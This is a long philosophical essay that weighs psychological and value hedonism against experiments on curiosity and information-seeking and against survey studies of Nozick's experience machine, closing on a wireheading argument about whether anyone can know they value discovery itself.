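Pleasure is someone's goal if she acts to get it, and it is the outcome if she gets it, whatever her goal was. Wilson (2005) found that the two can differ. People received a pleasant surprise, such as a dollar coin attached to a card, and the text on the card was either easy or hard to make sense of. Their good mood lasted longer when it was hard. But forecasters, who predicted how they would feel, overwhelmingly preferred the easy version and tended to expect a better mood from it. Making sense of the gift therefore reduced people's pleasure, which counts against pleasure as the outcome but not as the goal, because a hedonist can still say that people want to make sense of such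 things for the pleasure they wrongly expect.

### Four accounts of curiosity

The simplest hedonist account is that curiosity is anticipated pleasure. A person wants an answer because she expects to enjoy having it.

In George Loewenstein's information-gap theory (1994), curiosity arises when someone notices a gap between what she knows and what she wants to know. According to *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, Loewenstein thought that the gap causes discomfort and that closing it brings pleasure. A hedonist can therefore use his theory to argue that curious people want relief. The theory also predicts that people will be most curious about subjects they partly know. As *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* explains, someone who knows nothing about a subject can't tell what she is missing, and someone who knows nearly all of it has little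 left to find out.

On a third account, curiosity is a search for useful information. On a fourth, a curious person simply wants the answer. The four accounts differ about what she will do in unusual cases:

| What she wants | A useless answer | An answer she expects to hurt | Losing her curiosity without getting the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in the answer | Seeks it if it promises pleasure | Avoids it | Gains nothing |
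| Relief from not knowing | Seeks it if not knowing bothers her | Seeks it if not knowing hurts more | As good as the answer |
| Useful information | Ignores it | Seeks it if it is useful enough | Loses the use of it |
| The answer itself | Seeks it | Seeks it unless the hurt matters more to her | Misses what she wanted |

Most people probably have several of these motives, so one experiment is unlikely to show that any of them explains all curiosity.

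### Trivia questions and reward areas

Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, scanned the brains of 19 students while they read 40 trivia questions. The students silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and said how confident they were in the guess. Then they saw the answer.

Students were most curious when they thought their guess was about as likely to be right as wrong. If P is a student's confidence, from 0 to 1, the curve that best fitted the ratings was

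curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

This curve shows a student's curiosity in standard deviations (a measure of how much her ratings varied) above or below her own average. Her curiosity is about half a standard deviation below average when she is sure her guess is wrong, about half above at 46% confidence, and 0.88 below when she is certain she is right.

Loewenstein's theory predicts a curve like this, but P(1 − P) measures only uncertainty, so a person who wanted to settle open questions and felt no discomfort about them could produce the same curve. *The Curious U* describes an older theory that would also explain the curve, in which the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that curiosity depends on how uncertain and how important a matter is.

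Questions that made the students more curious produced more activity in the left caudate, part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. The caudate is also active when people expect other rewards, such as winning an auction. The nucleus accumbens, another part of the striatum that responds to rewards, showed no such difference. Kang and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the anticipation of rewarding information. They define a reward as something that "elicits approach and is worked for". People can work for things they don't enjoy, so this conclusion doesn't imply the pleasure account, though it sounds similar.

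Other studies have found striatal activity during unpleasant experiences and memory tasks, so Kang and colleagues also tested whether 30 more students would spend tokens or time to get answers. Ten students had 25 tokens to spend on 50 questions. The other 20 had to wait 5 to 25 seconds for each answer or skip it. Of the 30 students, 28 were more willing to spend tokens or wait when they were more curious. In the waiting group, each extra unit of curiosity added 3.7 seconds to the time a student waited. The students evidently wanted the answers, but possibly for the pleasure of learning them, so the result doesn't count against pleasure as either the goal or the outcome.

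*Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* reports that people who deliberately chose to see images of death, violence or harm had more activity in the caudate, the nucleus accumbens and several other regions. The researchers warn against concluding that the choice was "rewarding", since these regions are involved in many psychological processes. We therefore shouldn't infer pleasure from activity in these regions, and we can't tell from a scan like this whether someone expected to enjoy the picture.

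### Monkeys that wanted to know early

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) gave thirsty macaques trials in which their choices could not change what they got to drink.

 

On each trial, a monkey chose one of two coloured targets on a screen by looking at it, and a few seconds later received either a big or a small drink of water, with equal probability. Before the drink arrived, choosing one colour brought up a shape that showed which drink was coming, while choosing the other brought up a shape that gave no information about the drink. One of the two monkeys in the study chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other chose it almost always.

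The monkeys might have used the warning to prepare their mouths and enjoy the water more. To test this, the researchers added a second shape that always showed the size of the drink well before it came. The monkeys could now prepare whichever colour they chose, but they still preferred to know at once. When the researchers swapped the colours' meanings, the monkeys switched to the colour that was now informative.

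Nothing the monkeys learned could change the drink, so they weren't seeking information they could use. They may have been seeking pleasure. Suppose that learning a big drink is coming adds 3 units of pleasure to the wait, and learning that a small one is coming takes away 1. The informative colour then adds 1 unit on average, so a monkey that cares only about pleasure will choose it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that something like this could explain their results. *The value of what’s to come* develops the idea in a model of human choices, in which surprise at the news increases the value of looking forward to a reward. So the experiment doesn't count against pleasure as the goal, and the monkeys can't tell us whether they enjoyed the wait.

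*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a later version with three targets. Monkeys most preferred the target that always led to an informative shape, then the one that did so half the time, then the one that never did. Some animals will give up part of a reward for advance information.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 neurons they took to be dopamine neurons. Many of the neurons that responded to signs of a bigger drink also responded to the colour that promised information, more strongly in the monkey with the stronger preference for it. The researchers suggest that this could lead other parts of the brain to value water and information in a "common currency".

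This doesn't show that monkeys want both things only for some further reward. Money can measure the value of both bread and books, but people don't buy either for the sake of the price. The dopamine experiments on liking and wanting also suggest that these neurons drive effort or learning rather than produce pleasure.

Usefulness may still explain why animals came to want such information. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, compared several theories of why animals give up something for information about rewards they can't control. They found that human and animal preferences are well suited to solving problems that arise in natural environments, where early information often helps. This is a claim about why the desire arose, and a monkey can want to know what is coming without wanting the advantages that made its ancestors curious.

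Many people won't pay for useless information. In a school choice experiment (*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, 2026), participants could pay to learn about their own preferences even when they had no chance of admission to the school. About 17% were willing to pay something. Those participants tended to offer more when the information was useful, so curiosity seems to vary a good deal from person to person.

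### Risking a shock for an answer

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, showed people videos of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the solutions. Participants then saw a wheel of fortune showing the odds of a gamble, which they could accept or decline. If they accepted, they might see the solution after the experiment if they won, but could expect an electric shock if they lost. The chance of losing ranged from about 17% to 83%. On other trials the prize was food, and participants had fasted beforehand.

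In the first experiment, with 32 people, a one-unit rise in the rating of the trick or the food roughly doubled the odds of accepting the gamble. The effect didn't differ significantly between curiosity and hunger. Curious people might have been underestimating the risk, so in a second experiment 29 people also estimated their chance of winning. Their estimates didn't depend noticeably on how curious they were.

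Another 61 people took part while in a brain scanner, about half with magic tricks and half with trivia questions. The nucleus accumbens was more active when people first saw a trick, question or food that they later gambled for. The nucleus accumbens and the caudate were both more active when people decided to accept the gamble. The pattern was much the same for curiosity and food, though food had a somewhat stronger effect on these participants' choices, perhaps because preparing for the scan had left them hungrier.

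People in these experiments were willing to risk a painful shock for answers of no apparent use, but taking that risk doesn't show that they weren't after pleasure. Someone who risks a shock to learn the secret of a magic trick may want the pleasure of learning it, just as a hungry man who risks one for a biscuit may want the pleasure of eating it. A hedonist can therefore accept everything Lau and colleagues found.

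A related result is a little harder for the hedonist to explain. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that expecting to put more effort into getting an answer doesn't change how curious people are. If curiosity depended on how pleasant the whole process of finding out would be, we would expect hard work to reduce it. The hedonist can reply that curiosity depends only on the pleasure of having the answer, and that people consider the effort when deciding whether to look for it.

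### Pens, fingernails and insects

Hsee and Ruan's experiments in *The Pandora Effect* are harder for the hedonist to explain, because the answer itself was often unpleasant. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes them. In the first, 54 students who thought they were waiting for the real study could click ten pens to pass the time. For some students, five pens with red stickers gave a shock and five with green stickers didn't. For the others, all ten pens had yellow stickers, and the students knew only that some would give a shock.

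Students given yellow pens, which might or might not deliver a shock of about 60 volts, clicked about five of them on average. Students who knew which pens would shock them clicked about three, one green and two red. In a second study, each student saw pens of all three colours. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016) reports that these students clicked more yellow pens than either green or red ones.

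Boredom can't be the whole explanation, because both groups in the first study were waiting with nothing else to do. Some students may have found the uncertain pens more entertaining. The two clicks on red pens suggest people were also curious about what the shock felt like.

A third study used a screen with 48 buttons. Some were labelled as playing the sound of running water, some were labelled as playing fingernails on a chalkboard, and others had a question mark and were equally likely to play either. Students with mostly uncertain buttons clicked about 39 of them, while students with mostly labelled buttons clicked about 28. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards, which is clear evidence against the view that curiosity seeks pleasure.

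Hsee and Ruan go further and conclude that people will act to resolve uncertainty "even if they expect negative consequences". If so, these people weren't seeking pleasure either, unless they were seeking relief. But another of Hsee and Ruan's experiments offers the hedonist some support. Participants could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects. When they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked on fewer pictures and ended up happier.

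On one interpretation, people normally click without working out what will feel best, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a belief about pleasure lies behind every choice. The hedonist will reply that these people wanted to feel good all along and didn't think about how. Researchers could settle the matter by looking at people who predicted that revealing the insect would make them feel worse than leaving it hidden, but revealed it anyway.

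People also try to find out what they missed. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, scanned people playing a gambling game in which each pump of a balloon increases the winnings, but the balloon may burst and wipe them out. A player who stops early may want to know how much further she could have gone. The paper describes a strong urge to seek such information even though it can lead to regret. Again, this is evidence against pleasure as the outcome but not as the aim, since a player may look in the hope of learning that she stopped just in time.

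### Answers people would rather not have

Many people turn down free information, so not everyone wants every answer for its own sake. Kelly and Sharot's *Individual differences in information-seeking* (2021) cites a survey in which about half the respondents wanted to know whether they had a genetic predisposition to cancer. People were also evenly split over whether they wanted to know the estimated global temperature in 2100.

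The people who declined the cancer information were presumably protecting themselves from distress, but they may also have wanted to know. A man who turns down a delicious meal because of an allergy may still want the meal. Avoidance is therefore evidence against the idea that people want knowledge whatever the consequences, but it supports hedonism only if people always choose the option they expect to feel better.

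Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, propose that people consider how information will affect their actions, their feelings and their thinking. Each effect can be good or bad, and people combine them into an overall value. In symbols:

value of knowing = β₁ × usefulness + β₂ × feeling + β₃ × understanding

The βs are weights that differ between people. A person seeks the information if the total is positive and avoids it if the total is negative.

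Kelly and Sharot tested this in five studies with 543 people. In the first, participants imagined that their friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence and unreliability, and said how much they wanted to know each rating. They also said how useful it would be to know, how they would feel if they found out and if they never did, and how often they thought about the trait. The last rating, at best a rough measure of understanding, stood in for the third part of the model, on the theory that people want information connected with much else in their minds.

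Among the 80 people in the analysis, each of the three factors predicted wanting to know after controlling for the other two, with estimated weights of 0.114 for usefulness, 0.123 for feeling and 0.091 for frequency of thought. A model with all three did better than thirteen alternatives. Feeling was the dominant motive for 27.5% of people, frequency of thought for about 26% and usefulness for 20%, while the rest had no clearly dominant motive.

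A hedonist can say that people want useful information for the pleasure it will eventually bring, but it is harder to explain why someone would want information about a trait just because she often thinks about it, once we have allowed for how she expects to feel. This is modest evidence against pleasure as the only goal, because the offers were imaginary and people may not be good at rating their expected feelings. If those ratings missed some of the pleasure people expected, the ratings of how often they thought about the trait could have picked it up.

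### Curiosity as a pain

The hedonist's best reply is that curiosity can itself be painful. The student with the yellow pens can't stand not knowing, so she clicks to make the feeling stop, even though she may get a shock. If she feels worse afterwards, she misjudged whether clicking or not knowing would be more unpleasant. She wanted relief from pain, so she isn't a counterexample to hedonism.

Some evidence suggests that people seek answers to relieve the discomfort of being curious. Scientific American's *Curiosity Prepares the Brain for Better Learning* mentions the neuroscientist Marieke Jepma's finding that being curious can be unpleasant. *Psychological uncertainty in human experience and behavior*, a review, separates "interest curiosity" from "deprivation curiosity", in which people explore to escape not knowing and which is linked with an intolerance of uncertainty. But Lau and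 colleagues, in their study of magic tricks, say that few experiments directly support the claim that curiosity is unpleasant. They prefer to explain it as a pull towards the answer, like the "wanting" that food can trigger. However, they didn't measure how being curious felt, so they can't rule out that people seek answers for relief.

Kelly and Sharot's results also bear on the reply, because how often people thought about a topic made a difference even after expected pain of not knowing was included in the measure of feeling. They measured feeling as the difference between how people expected to feel if they found out and if they never did.

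A better test would separate relief from curiosity from getting the answer. Suppose we show people magic tricks, then let them either see the solution or play a game absorbing enough to make them stop caring about the trick. They try both options several times and report how they feel. We keep only the tricks whose solutions are dull enough that the game brings just as much relief and pleasure. Then we show them new tricks of the same kind and charge slightly more for the solution than for the game.

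Someone who only wants relief should choose the game, but someone who wants to know how the trick works should often be willing to pay more to find out, even though she expects to feel no better for it. Before she chose, we would have to ask how she expected to feel and check that she believed the game would work. If she still paid more, that would count against both pleasure and relief as her goal. If nearly everyone switched to the game as soon as it became cheaper, the hedonist would have good evidence that curiosity about magic tricks is a wish for relief. Lau's gamblers and Hsee and Ruan's students had no option like the game and could only get the answer or go on wondering.

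### Enjoying the search and wanting the answer

A reader of detective novels may want to know who the murderer is, yet be annoyed if a friend tells her on page ten, because she wants to work it out, or at least follow the detective while he does. But a woman whose brother has been murdered wants the killer's name, and would be glad to be told immediately.

Berlyne similarly distinguished specific exploration, in which people try to settle a particular question, from diversive exploration, in which they look for something new because they are bored. The trivia experiments are about specific exploration. Clicking the pens may involve both, since a student learns whether a pen gives a shock and also passes the time.

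In a 2022 study, *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, participants' behavior fit a wish to explore better than a wish to resolve uncertainty. They were asked to entertain themselves with their own thoughts, but could also give themselves shocks. When offered four kinds of shock, they showed no clear preference for the one with unpredictable strength, and a large majority tried all four. Fewer people shocked themselves when they had been able to try each strength beforehand. Many said in interviews that they were curious, for instance about how two shocks would compare. A small minority gave themselves hundreds of shocks, which is hard to explain as curiosity.

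The hedonist has a stronger case with exploration than with answers, because many people explore for fun and stop when it stops being fun. But people can also explore for what they may learn. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes the "learning progress" account, on which a key trigger of curiosity is how fast someone's picture of the world is improving. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) separates the value of answering one question from the value of the further questions it opens up. It adds that a scientist may keep a promising hypothesis open so that she can run a more informative experiment. She puts off the satisfaction of an answer, perhaps because she wants a better one.

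## What people choose when offered a perfect illusion

In the curiosity experiments, people gave up a little comfort to learn the answer to a minor question. Robert Nozick asked his readers about a much larger trade, giving up contact with the real world for any experiences they liked.

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. All the while, you are floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose two years of experiences from a large library. After those two years, you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. While you are inside, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside, and Nozick sets aside the problem of who would look after the machines. He asks whether you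 would plug in for life.

Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989 and removed some distractions. Users can now program the rest of their lives in one go, so they never have to come out and face the truth. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines. Users won't remember plugging in, and a random device can provide uncertainty, so a scientist inside needn't know how her experiment will turn out. Nozick adds that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build such a machine, and that we shouldn't compare life inside it with a life of torture. He wants to know whether a life inside could be as good as any life there is.

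Nozick thinks we want three things besides experiences. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct. In 1989 he included "exploring reality" in this contact, and a cosmologist in the tank could explore only a sky that somebody had programmed.

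Nozick then imagines machines that supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would make you the sort of person you want to be, and a result machine would bring about in the world whatever you would have achieved yourself. It could make the cosmologist's discovery appear in a journal while she floated in the tank. Nozick finds such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

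### What a refusal would prove

Nozick didn't mention hedonism in 1974, as Heathwood points out, but other philosophers soon used the machine against it. "Then along comes Nozick," the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp told the New Statesman (2025), "and apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish." Psychological hedonism and value hedonism need separate arguments, however. Against psychological hedonism, the argument is short:

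1. If people ultimately wanted only their own pleasure, they would plug in whenever they believed that the machine would give them more of it.
2. Some people believe this and still refuse.
3. So some people ultimately want something other than their own pleasure.

If psychological hedonism is a claim about everybody, one person who refuses Nozick's experience machine is enough to refute it, provided she believes the machine would give her more pleasure. She may not believe this just because Nozick says so.

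The argument against value hedonism has more steps. It concerns what is good for the person who plugs in, whatever happens to everyone else:

1. Most reasonable people refuse to plug in.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of this, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. So pleasure isn't the only thing that is good for people in itself.

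The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recommends reading the argument as a search for the best explanation. It would fail as a strict deduction, because most people might want something that isn't worth having. A hedonist can therefore accept that people refuse the machine, then offer a better explanation at either of the middle steps. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, reject the second step because people's answers change greatly when the scenario is rewritten in ways that weren't supposed to matter.

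Crisp gives an argument that doesn't depend on what anyone would choose. He describes a rich and pleasant life in which someone writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. A second life feels exactly the same throughout but takes place in an experience machine. A value hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for the people living them, but most of us think the first is better. The argument doesn't count against psychological hedonism, which isn't about what makes a life good.

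### Offers that leave out different things

A person could turn down Nozick's machine because she would lose her friends, have false beliefs, or no longer do anything. Other imaginary offers separate some of these losses. The experience pill in the last row, invented by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, only makes people feel better.

| Offer | What she gets | Her beliefs | Other people |
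|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Any experiences she likes | Mostly false | Imitations |
| Nozick's shared machine | The same | False about her surroundings | Real |
| Pleasure machine in deep space | The greatest possible pleasure | Not specified | None |
| Discovery pill | The joy of a discovery | False about that discovery | Real |
| Experience pill | More pleasure | Unchanged | Real |

In the shared machine, everyone floats in the same tank and experiences a matching part of the same illusion. Nozick thinks this is less objectionable than being in the machine alone, but still objectionable. Suppose the programmers gave the illusory world its own consistent laws. A physicist could then discover those laws with real colleagues, though they would all mistake them for the laws of nature. She would have company and something to explore, so if she still refused to enter, it might be because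 she wants to know about this universe in particular.

Sending Muehlhauser's pleasure machine into deep space removes one reason for distrust but leaves the user extremely isolated. A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* said he would mind being alone even if he never felt or believed that he was, but thought he would probably accept the machine if the only alternative was his present life. Muehlhauser cites no survey for his claim that most people refuse.

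Kelly Inglis (2021) surveyed people at a Chinese university about a machine that gives pure pleasure without any imitation of the world. She asked them to imagine every sentient being connected to one, and then asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. But she asked about the future of the world, not what participants wanted for themselves, so some may have objected on moral grounds.

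Of all these offers, the discovery pill makes the smallest change to someone's life. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine and 53% would accept a different pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this pill may change how people feel without changing how they perceive the world, somewhat like amphetamines. The discovery pill also makes a person believe she has found something out, so we can't use 53% as an estimate of how many people would take it.

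### Learning that you are already inside

People who turn down the machine also keep the life they have, so status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are, could explain why so many refuse. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested testing this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students whether they would stay connected to an experience machine. In the wording reproduced in *a response to experience machine* (2022), the people running the machine apologise for connecting you by mistake instead of someone else. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

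24 students read each version. In one, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay in the machine. In another, the student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 50% chose to stay. When students were told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% chose to stay.

Many accounts of this study give only the prison result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, without mentioning the prison. Someone can care a great deal about reality and still prefer an illusion to being in prison. Nozick had also asked readers not to compare the machine with terrible alternatives.

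The Monaco version is more informative. In Weijers's (2013) *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality after reading Nozick's own scenario. If those students had refused the machine only because people like to stay where they are, we would expect about 84% of De Brigard's students to stay in the machine, but half of them chose to leave the life they knew for Monaco. The comparison is rough because De Brigard never gave his own students Nozick's scenario, so it relies on two different groups, and because life as a millionaire has its own attractions.

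The students who stayed may also have had a better reason than habit. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine means losing every relationship you think you have. He tested a more varied group of people in two countries and found that 71% would stay if returning to reality meant starting again from nothing. A woman who stays for her husband, even though he is simulated, has a reason beyond fear of change.

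In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks status quo bias may explain the refusals, and adds that people may dislike risk. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. His argument is stronger against the claim that reality is valuable than against the claim that people want more than pleasure. If someone refuses a happier life merely to keep the one she has, she is still giving up pleasure for something else. The psychological hedonist would have to add that she dreads the change, or that she overestimates how much she would miss.

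### Distrust of the machine

Nozick says the machine works perfectly, but many people don't really accept this. Weijers asked his students to explain their choices, and 34% of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the scenario, such as that the machine might break down or wouldn't be as enjoyable as promised. Their refusals are consistent with psychological hedonism, because these students didn't expect more pleasure from the machine.

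Weijers attributed another 10% of the refusals to an overactive imagination, because these students called the machine scary or unnatural. This seems unfair to some of them, since Nozick also gave the machine's artificiality as a reason for refusing. Even if we leave out both groups, about three-quarters of the remaining students refused, so distrust explains only part of the result.

Some philosophers have a more serious worry, that the person who enters the machine may not survive. Christopher Belshaw argues that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd, so the machine would have to alter her mind greatly to keep her believing it. The same is true of a mediocre chemist who seems to win three Nobel Prizes. If the changes are large enough, the happy laureate may not be the same person as the chemist, and the chemist would then have a good hedonistic reason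 to refuse. We can stipulate that she survives, but a reader may not be able to believe it.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people much to stick to the scenario as described or to answer consistently. Guido Löhr (2018) compared philosophers with other people and found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the others, had either rejected part of the scenario or added something to it. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the machine were also inconsistent, and only slightly less so than everyone else's.

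### Duties and attachments to other people

Nozick also says that nobody needs you to stay outside the machine, but one philosopher in Löhr's study answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Another worried that his girlfriend would be sad. If they refused out of duty, they may still believe the machine would be better for them, so their refusals aren't evidence against value hedonism about a person's own good.

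To measure how much other people matter, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a permanent place in an experience machine in 2062. In the scenario, they had already tried such a machine, and their experiences in it had been vastly more enjoyable and free of illness. They would never meet a real person inside, but would seem to meet improved versions of their favourite people. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on family and friends and say what would be best for themselves, and 42% said they should accept.

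Weijers then told another 101 people the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. This time 68% said they should accept. He concludes that reality loses about half its value for people when they lose their existing relationships.

Duty may explain some of the 26-point difference, since nobody would be left to look after. But people may also want to be with those they love. If a man stays out of the machine to be with his actual wife, even though it would give him a more agreeable imitation, he wants something other than his own experience. His preference is as much of a problem for psychological hedonism as a scientist's desire for an actual discovery, but it isn't evidence about whether people value discovery.

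The 32% who refused in the second survey are more interesting because they thought it best to stay in the real world even though they had nobody left there and the machine promised far more enjoyment. Some of them presumably distrusted the machine or preferred a familiar life, but it would be surprising if none of them cared about reality.

### Choosing for a stranger called Boris

Weijers's 2012 experiment included a scenario meant to reduce all these distortions at once. A stranger, Boris, has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked participants to ignore the effects on other people and say which would be best for Boris. About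 80 students answered, and 55% chose the machine.

Weijers raised support for the machine from 16% to 55% by changing the scenario in stages. Removing irrelevant factors, while still asking students about themselves, raised it by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12. All three differences were larger than chance would easily explain.

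The Boris scenario tests value hedonism better than it tests what people want. Someone may think a stranger would be better off in the machine and still want reality for herself, just as a mountaineer may advise strangers to stay off the mountain. When the students chose for themselves, only about a third accepted even the cleaned-up offer.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris would also have a much more pleasant life in the machine. A student who thought reality was good in itself, but a lot of pleasure was better, would choose the machine for him. De Brigard's results suggest that many people think this way, because far more preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

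Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's study didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, a mistake that severely undermines it according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself. If many participants had been indifferent, we would also expect about half of those people to have chosen the machine.

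A more serious problem is that, in this version, Boris loses nothing by living in reality. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality for him, in case reality matters too. Rowland's survey is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

### Whether pleasure explains the refusals

Matthew Silverstein (2000) argues that people refuse the machine because of the desire for pleasure, which he thinks shapes all our other desires. On his account, we have come to want real friends and real achievements because they usually make us happy, and we go on wanting them even in the unusual case Nozick describes, where they wouldn't.

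The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Silverstein assumes psychological hedonism, which the refusals seem to refute. To defend it, he would have to say that people who knowingly choose less pleasure are acting on an unconscious desire for more. The encyclopedia grants that pleasure may partly explain the refusals. Just as some people put off going to the dentist because they can't face the next half-hour, a person may refuse the machine because she can't face plugging in, even though Nozick tells her to ignore that moment.

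Silverstein's argument is stronger if we take it as a claim about how people came to want reality. It then challenges the inference from what people want to what is good, because they would want reality whether or not it was valuable in itself. But the argument no longer supports psychological hedonism. On this interpretation, Silverstein agrees that the cosmologist wants to know about the universe and only denies that her desire is evidence that this knowledge is valuable.

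A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay suggests that the brain checks whether each pleasure has a real source, and values it differently if it does. On this view, people would refuse the machine to avoid losing a special kind of pleasure. But Nozick points out that the machine can also produce the feeling of being in touch with reality. People would therefore lose the special pleasure only if it depended on the contact being real, and in that case a person who wanted it would want more than a feeling.

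Crisp, himself a hedonist, accepts that his discoverer's life seems better than the identical life in the machine, and tries to explain why it seems that way. According to Heathwood, Crisp argues that people benefit, in evolutionary and other ways, from tending to believe that things besides pleasure are good in themselves. For instance, a forager who cared about finding actual berries would eat better than one who was content to feel successful. We would then believe that achievement is good in itself even if it weren't.

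This might be right, but evolution presumably also led us to think pleasure is good. An animal that didn't care for the pleasures of food and sex wouldn't leave many descendants. Crisp needs a reason to trust our belief that pleasure is good while doubting our belief that discovery is. He could say that we know pleasure is good by feeling it. Anyone who finds this convincing can use Crisp's explanation to defend value hedonism. The explanation doesn't support psychological hedonism, because the forager really does want the berries.

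Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that we prefer life outside the tank for moral reasons, because someone who makes a real discovery contributes something to the world and the person in the tank doesn't. We can partly test this by making the discovery useless. Suppose a scientist works out how many moons a distant planet had a billion years ago and dies before she can tell anyone. Some people will still think her life went better than that of someone in a tank who only seemed to find this out. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are probably right about the people who no longer see any difference.

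### What the surveys didn't ask

None of these surveys asked people whether they would give up pleasure for a real discovery. Boris's goals are unspecified. Crisp's first life includes scientific discoveries, but also love, courage and a great novel, and a reader could prefer it for any of these.

Choosing the machine over reality doesn't necessarily mean giving up all discoveries. Nozick allows that you might learn things in the machine. If a mathematician could still think for herself inside, she could prove real theorems, so unlike the cosmologist, she could plug in without giving up her main interest. Nozick doubts, though, that anyone in the machine would make choices.

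The surveys make it likely that some people want more than their own pleasure, especially those who chose reality when they expected to enjoy it less. This removes one objection to the idea that scientists want actual discoveries, since people can evidently want things outside their own minds. But the surveys are only weak evidence that discovery is one of those things. The respondents were also considering imaginary offers, so they may not know what they would do if the offers were real.

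*Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023) describes an experiment with real choices. Participants decide which of two objects another person, Alex, will receive. Alex prefers one of them, but in some cases he won't know which one he got. The experiment measures how much participants will pay for him to get the one he prefers when his beliefs will be the same either way. This is close to the choice between making a discovery and only feeling that you have made one, except that participants choose for someone else, and he only wants an object.

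A survey about discovery could ask scientists to imagine that they solved a problem of no practical use years ago and are still proud of it. Half would learn that their solution is correct, and that a pill could replace it with a false one they would enjoy more. The other half would learn that their solution is false, and that they could have the true one but would enjoy it less. Both groups would forget the choice, which would affect nobody else, and could answer that they didn't care which solution they had. If most of the second group wanted the true solution, status quo bias couldn't explain it, because they would have to give up the solution they already had.

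## How someone could know that they value discovery itself

A scientist can sincerely say that she wants the true solution and still be wrong about what she wants. In the June 2011 LessWrong post "Why No Wireheading?", a contributor writing as muflax raises this doubt about everyone who refuses to wirehead. Muflax compares talk of "valuing" something to talk of feeling the presence of the Holy Ghost, because in both cases people notice something odd in themselves and jump to a very specific conclusion about it. Muflax asks how they know that it is a value, what it is about, or whether they are mistaken, when the feeling could have a physical cause such as indigestion.

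Muflax suspects that people confuse their feelings about predicted states of the world with caring about those states. In muflax's view, people predict which actions will bring rewards, meaning enjoyable feelings of any kind, and then take those actions. If muflax "wanted" something and got it without any such feeling, muflax would blame a bad prediction rather than conclude that the thing was valuable for its own sake.

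Applied to discovery, the argument might go like this:

1. When a scientist thinks about making a discovery, she has a feeling about it.
2. This feeling is her only evidence that she values discovery for its own sake.
3. She would have the same feeling if she wanted only the joy she expects from discovery.
4. So she has no good reason to think that she values discovery for its own sake.

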